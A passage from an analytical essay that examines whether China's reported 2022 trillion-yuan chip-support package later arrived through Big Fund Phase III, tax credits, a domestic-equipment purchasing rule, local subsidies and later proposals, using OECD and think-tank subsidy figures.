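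The Big Fund's history can also explain Phase III without treating it as a replacement for the reported package. The earlier rounds came in 2014 and 2019, so another was due in 2024. The second round was about 1.47 times the size of the first, and the same growth again gives 300 billion yuan, the target that Reuters reported. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, but someone could have used them to predict the date and approximate size of Phase III without knowing about the reported package.

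Phase III was therefore more likely the Big Fund's next regular round than a replacement for the package. American controls and the dispute over subsidies may have made it larger or increased the share going to equipment. But Phase III helps toolmakers develop better machines, whereas the reported package would have paid fabs to choose them. In December 2025 officials were reportedly considering new chip incentives, so they do not seem to have thought Phase III made such support unnecessary.

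## Did the support arrive in other forms?

Beijing could have delivered the reported package in pieces, through tax notices, investment funds such as Phase III, and instructions to chipmakers, without ever publishing a total. It had reason to keep quiet because it feared provoking Washington, as American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* also argues.

The view that the support arrived in other forms is hard to disprove. China supported its chipmakers before 2022 and would have continued without any new plan, so almost any later measure can be counted as part of the package. It helps to consider the reported elements one at a time.

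| What Zhu reported | What appeared later | Public document? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credits and other tax relief | An extra credit for value-added tax and a larger research deduction | Yes |
| A start in early 2023, for five years | Both tax measures run from January 2023 to December 2027 | Yes |
| A 20% subsidy for Chinese chipmaking equipment | No publicly known national scheme on these terms; a reported rule that new fabs buy half their equipment from Chinese makers | No, for either |
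| Money to build and modernise plants | Phase III's investments and local support | Yes for Phase III, patchy for local support |
| More than 1 trillion yuan | No chip programme of that size | No |

### The 2023 tax measures

The tax relief is the closest match to the reported package. A company normally charges value-added tax (VAT) on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases and hands the difference to the state. Under a 2023 notice, Circular 17, chip companies can subtract 115% of the VAT on eligible purchases, according to the accountancy firm EY. The notice covers chip design, manufacturing, packaging and testing companies, and suppliers of equipment and materials.

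A fab that buys a machine for 100 million yuan pays another 13 million yuan in VAT at China's standard rate of 13%. It would normally subtract that 13 million from the VAT due on its own sales, but under Circular 17 it subtracts 14.95 million, a gain of 1.95 million yuan. The reported subsidy would have been 20 million yuan for the same machine, about ten times as much, but only if the machine was Chinese. EY mentions no such condition for the tax credit, so the credit does little to change a fab's choice of supplier.

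The money may also come late. In a separate notice, the finance ministry and the tax administration gave other advanced manufacturers an extra 5% VAT credit, which a company must carry forward if it owes no VAT in a given period. If the chip credit works the same way, a new fab that is buying machines but not yet selling chips gets nothing until it owes VAT.

The credit also could not account for much of a trillion yuan. China's chip sales came to 1.73 trillion yuan in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Even if chip companies had spent that entire amount on purchases taxed at 13%, the extra credit would have been worth about 34 billion yuan, or a sixth of the reported package's annual average. Companies also have to get onto an official list, and those on the 2024 list had to apply again in autumn 2025,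 according to a notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, *关于开展 2025 年度享受增值税加计抵减政策的集成电路企业清单制定工作的通知* (2025).

China Daily's *China offers R&D tax cut for integrated-circuit, machine-tool firms* (2023) reported that the research deduction came in September 2023, backdated to January. Under the text from China's Ministry of Finance, a chip company can deduct its research costs from taxable profit, plus a further 120% of those costs. On 100 million yuan of research, the further deduction saves 30 million yuan at the standard profit tax rate of 25%. But most Chinese companies could already deduct an extra 100%, so the chip industry's advantage was worth only 5 million yuan. It was worth even less to companies that had no profits to tax, or that Document No. 8 of 2020 had already exempted.

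The dates of the tax breaks fit what Zhu's sources expected, but Beijing might well have granted them without any chip package. It was extending tax relief to manufacturers in general and gave chip companies a better rate. Makers of machine tools got the same research deduction, and the 5% VAT credit for other manufacturers runs for the same five years.

### Getting fabs to buy Chinese machines

The 20% subsidy would best identify the package, but no national scheme on those terms is publicly known. That is only moderate evidence that none exists, since Beijing could run one without publishing it. American Affairs mentions reports from early 2023 that the government had picked five companies for privileged access to state research: Huawei, SMIC, Yangtze Memory, NAURA and AMEC. It quotes a "well-placed observer" who said that the state would subsidise them to make and use Chinese tools "without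 any funding cap". Officials have not confirmed this. Uncapped subsidies for five chosen companies would also differ from the general refund Zhu described, which would be open to any fab at a fixed rate.

SMIC's accounts leave limited room for a hidden refund. Zhu He and Guo Kai, economists at the Chinese think tank CF40, studied the disclosed subsidies of listed companies in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*. They put SMIC's at 2.3% of revenue in 2025, down from nearly 5% in 2018. If all of that had been a 20% refund on Chinese machines, SMIC would have bought machines worth 11.5% of its revenue, a modest amount for a company building new fabs, and received no other grants. This is not conclusive, because accounting rules let companies spread a grant for a machine over the machine's life.

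Such tests are also getting harder to run. The OECD, which tracks industrial subsidies, reports that many Chinese companies that used to list their government grants individually now disclose only the total.

Beijing reportedly required the purchases instead. On 30 December 2025 Reuters, citing three people, reported that chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand plants had to show through their procurement tenders that at least half the equipment would be Chinese. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) carries the full story. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they make allowances for shortages and relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are not yet fully available. The rule is unpublished, so it rests on the same kind of evidence as the 2022 package.

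The 50% rule has the same aim as the reported subsidy, but the fab bears the cost instead of the treasury. Under the refund, a fab could still have imported a machine whenever it expected the losses from using a Chinese one to exceed the refund. Under the rule, it may have to buy the Chinese machine anyway and absorb the loss. Half of China's equipment spending in 2025 was about 175 billion yuan, so a 20% refund on that half would have cost the treasury 35 billion yuan. A purchasing rule was an obvious alternative for officials who thought chip subsidies were wasteful.

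Reuters does not specify whether "half" means half the machines or half the money, which makes a large difference if the most expensive tools are still foreign. It is also too early to credit the rule with much. NAURA's revenue rose 30% in the first half of 2025 and AMEC's rose 44%, but Reuters' sources said officials had told chipmakers about the requirement "in recent months", so most of that growth probably came before it. A former NAURA employee said instead that American restrictions in 2023 had left Chinese fabs no choice but to work with local suppliers. The domestic market for Chinese lithography equipment was still tiny. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth around 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan, so most were presumably for parts.

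Local governments also subsidise toolmakers and fabs. Ho (2025), in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, describes provinces, cities and districts competing to build up their own chip companies. Shenzhen, which has many chip designers, is paying to develop fabs that can rival those of Beijing and Shanghai, and it also backs the toolmaker SiCarrier. According to Ho, local governments support every stage of production, including the phones, cars and servers that use the chips. A city that helps pay for a fab creates a customer for toolmakers, much as the reported subsidy would have done. But cities were doing this for their own benefit long before December 2022, so their spending is unlikely to have been part of a national package.

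### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 12 December 2025, almost exactly three years after the Reuters article, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering 200 billion to 500 billion yuan of subsidies and other financing for chipmakers. The amounts and recipients were still undecided, according to the version Financial Express reprinted as *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025). The new money would be separate from existing programmes such as Phase III, according to Asianet Newsable's *China Mulls Up To $70 Billion Chip Incentives Amid Growing US Rivalry* (2025).

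As in 2022, retellings made the package sound more certain than the original reporting did. The Financial Express headline described China as preparing $70 billion, the top of a range that starts at $28 billion. Trivium China's *China reportedly considering tremendously large chip support package* (2025) stayed closer to Bloomberg's wording, describing a package that Beijing was considering. No decision to adopt it was publicly known by early December 2026. The government's five-year plan for electronics manufacturing, released that September, ranks chips first among the industrial foundations to be strengthened, but People's Daily Online's account of the plan includes no sum for chip support.

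The 2025 proposal is evidence against the idea that other support had already matched the reported package. If tax relief and Phase III had been enough, officials would have had less reason to discuss another half a trillion yuan, especially in subsidies, the form of support missing since 2022. However, the need had also grown, because Washington tightened its controls in October 2023 and again in late 2024, and demand for AI chips rose enormously. Officials could have met the need of 2022 and then faced a new one. The proposal shows more clearly that the argument Bloomberg described in January 2023 was still going on, and that supporters of direct subsidy were now asking for at most half as much.

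In June 2026, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), was drafting a much larger plan, a national network of AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. The network would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years, with most of the money coming from government bonds and state investment funds. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and at least 80% of the technology would have to come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

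The plan would help chipmakers by guaranteeing them customers. It would not give them 2 trillion yuan, or even 80% of it, because much of the cost of a data centre is not for chips. Even the money spent on chips is only partly support. If a state company pays 100 million yuan for Chinese processors when it could have bought the same computing power abroad for 80 million, the chipmaker's revenue is 100 million yuan but the subsidy is 20 million. The plan would also work one step further along the supply chain than the 2022 proposal, so toolmakers would gain only if chip companies expanded production and bought Chinese machines to do it.

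### Did the total reach a trillion yuan?

In March 2026, Zheng Shanjie, the NDRC's chairman, told a press conference that the government would put hundreds of billions of yuan, possibly up to a trillion, into chips, commercial satellites and computing power. This was an on-the-record statement by a senior official, which the 2022 package never had. Caixin Global's commentary *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026) mentions only chips in its title, and an attached AI-generated summary assigns them the whole sum, although Zheng's figure covered all three industries. His total may also include the incentives discussed in December 2025 or part of the data-centre plan, so adding it to either could count the same money twice.

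The announcements easily add up to more than a trillion yuan. By Fortune's figures, the three phases of the Big Fund have registered capital of 686.8 billion yuan, and adding the top of the range in the December 2025 proposal brings the total to nearly 1.19 trillion. More than half of that is a commitment to buy shares, spread over two decades, and nobody is known to have approved the rest.

Double counting can push the total higher still. Listing both Phase III and its sub-fund Guotou Jixin, for example, counts about 71 billion yuan twice. Shanghai Guosheng Group's 30 billion yuan commitment to Phase III could likewise be counted as both national and Shanghai support. Some of the money also never came from taxpayers. The state insurer China Life plans to supply 4.999 billion yuan of a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to Li (2026) in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund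 under Beijing's patient capital strategy*. China Life is investing this money and expects to get it back with a return.

Loans cause the same problem. If a state bank lends a fab 1 billion yuan at 2 percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy is 20 million yuan a year. A total that includes the whole billion overstates the first year's subsidy by a factor of fifty.

The OECD's database, released in June 2026, estimates what companies actually gained from government support. It counts grants, reductions in corporate income tax and the interest that companies saved on cheap loans. It doesn't yet count equity provided on favourable terms, so it excludes the Big Fund, and it may also exclude the 2023 VAT credit. The OECD estimates that the companies in the database, which span 15 industries worldwide, received $108 billion in 2024. The reported package, at about $29 billion a year,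 would have equalled more than a quarter of that.

The OECD estimates that subsidies to Chinese chip companies equaled nearly 10% of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with an industry average of just over 2% worldwide. If the Chinese rate had applied to all of China's chip sales in 2025, support would have been about 173 billion yuan, close to the reported package's 200 billion a year. At SMIC's rate of 2.3%, which covers only grants, it would have been 40 billion. Neither rate is a good guide to the whole industry. The OECD samples large companies, its rate predates three years of fast sales growth, and industry sales figures can count the same chip at more than one stage of production.

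Chinese chipmakers were already receiving support at a high rate in 2021 and 2022, before Reuters reported the package. A later total of a trillion yuan could therefore come mostly from continuing older programmes, and would not show that the package had arrived.

Zhu and Guo's figures for grants make a sharp rise after 2022 look unlikely. They cover more than 5,300 listed companies in all industries except finance. Total disclosed subsidies peaked at 227.2 billion yuan in 2022 and fell every year afterwards, to 175.8 billion in 2025. About a third went to what Zhu and Guo call the new economy, which includes most chip companies along with makers of batteries, electric cars and much else. Together, these companies received less than 60 billion yuan in 2025. If listed chip companies had received grants on the scale of the reported package, these figures would almost certainly show it, though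 unlisted companies could have received more.

The two economists wrote their article to rebut the OECD, mainly over its treatment of cheap loans. They say the OECD treats China's benchmark lending rate as the best rate available, although banks priced 48.8% of loans below it in March 2026. If they are right, the OECD overstates Chinese subsidies overall. Its chip figures should be less affected, because the OECD finds that technology companies rely less on cheap loans and more on tax relief.

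A comparison reported by Tom's Hardware puts China's spending on its chip industry from 2014 to 2023 at 3.6 times that of the United States. That period ends before Phase III and before most of the American CHIPS Act money was paid out, so a later end date could give quite a different ratio. The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that lists of announced programmes "cannot provide even a ballpark number", because China has no American-style standards for disclosing public spending.

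Direct subsidies from the central government almost certainly did not reach a trillion yuan between 2023 and 2026. A broad total that includes tax relief, local grants and the benefit of cheap capital might have come close, but the published data are too poor to tell.

### How much central money explains

Some analysts think it is a mistake to focus on how much Beijing spends. Ho argues that competition between local governments has been instrumental in the industry's rise, and that outsiders give too much credit to programmes such as the Big Fund. This competition wastes money because cities keep weak companies going, but it also pushes down prices, forces companies to cut costs and gives them the production experience to do so. Ho's examples include the memory makers CXMT in Hefei and Yangtze Memory in Wuhan.

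American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* gives a similar role to companies. It describes an industry that resists central planning, with Beijing relying on Huawei in particular to lead work on technologies that Washington has cut off. But the state is still involved, as one observer told the magazine that the NDRC had given Huawei "a blank check".

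Ho's case is persuasive about who makes the decisions, but less so about the money. Yangtze Memory is a local champion that also received billions of dollars from the Big Fund and other state investors, so its success could reflect central support as well as local initiative. Ho also sets aside "a few headline-grabbing failures", which makes local policy look better than it would in a full count. Local subsidies are also a form of state support. The OECD attributes almost 60% of Chinese companies' gains in global market share from 2005 to 2023 to the support they received, compared with about 22% for growing companies worldwide. That estimate covers 15 industries and does not isolate chips, but it is compatible with Ho's argument because it does not distinguish between central and local support.

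It is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Guo's conclusion that even a complete withdrawal of subsidies would do little harm to China's newer industries. They point out that SMIC's subsidies exceeded its net profit in 2018 but equalled 22% of it in 2025. But the ratio would also have fallen if heavy subsidies had helped a weak company become profitable.
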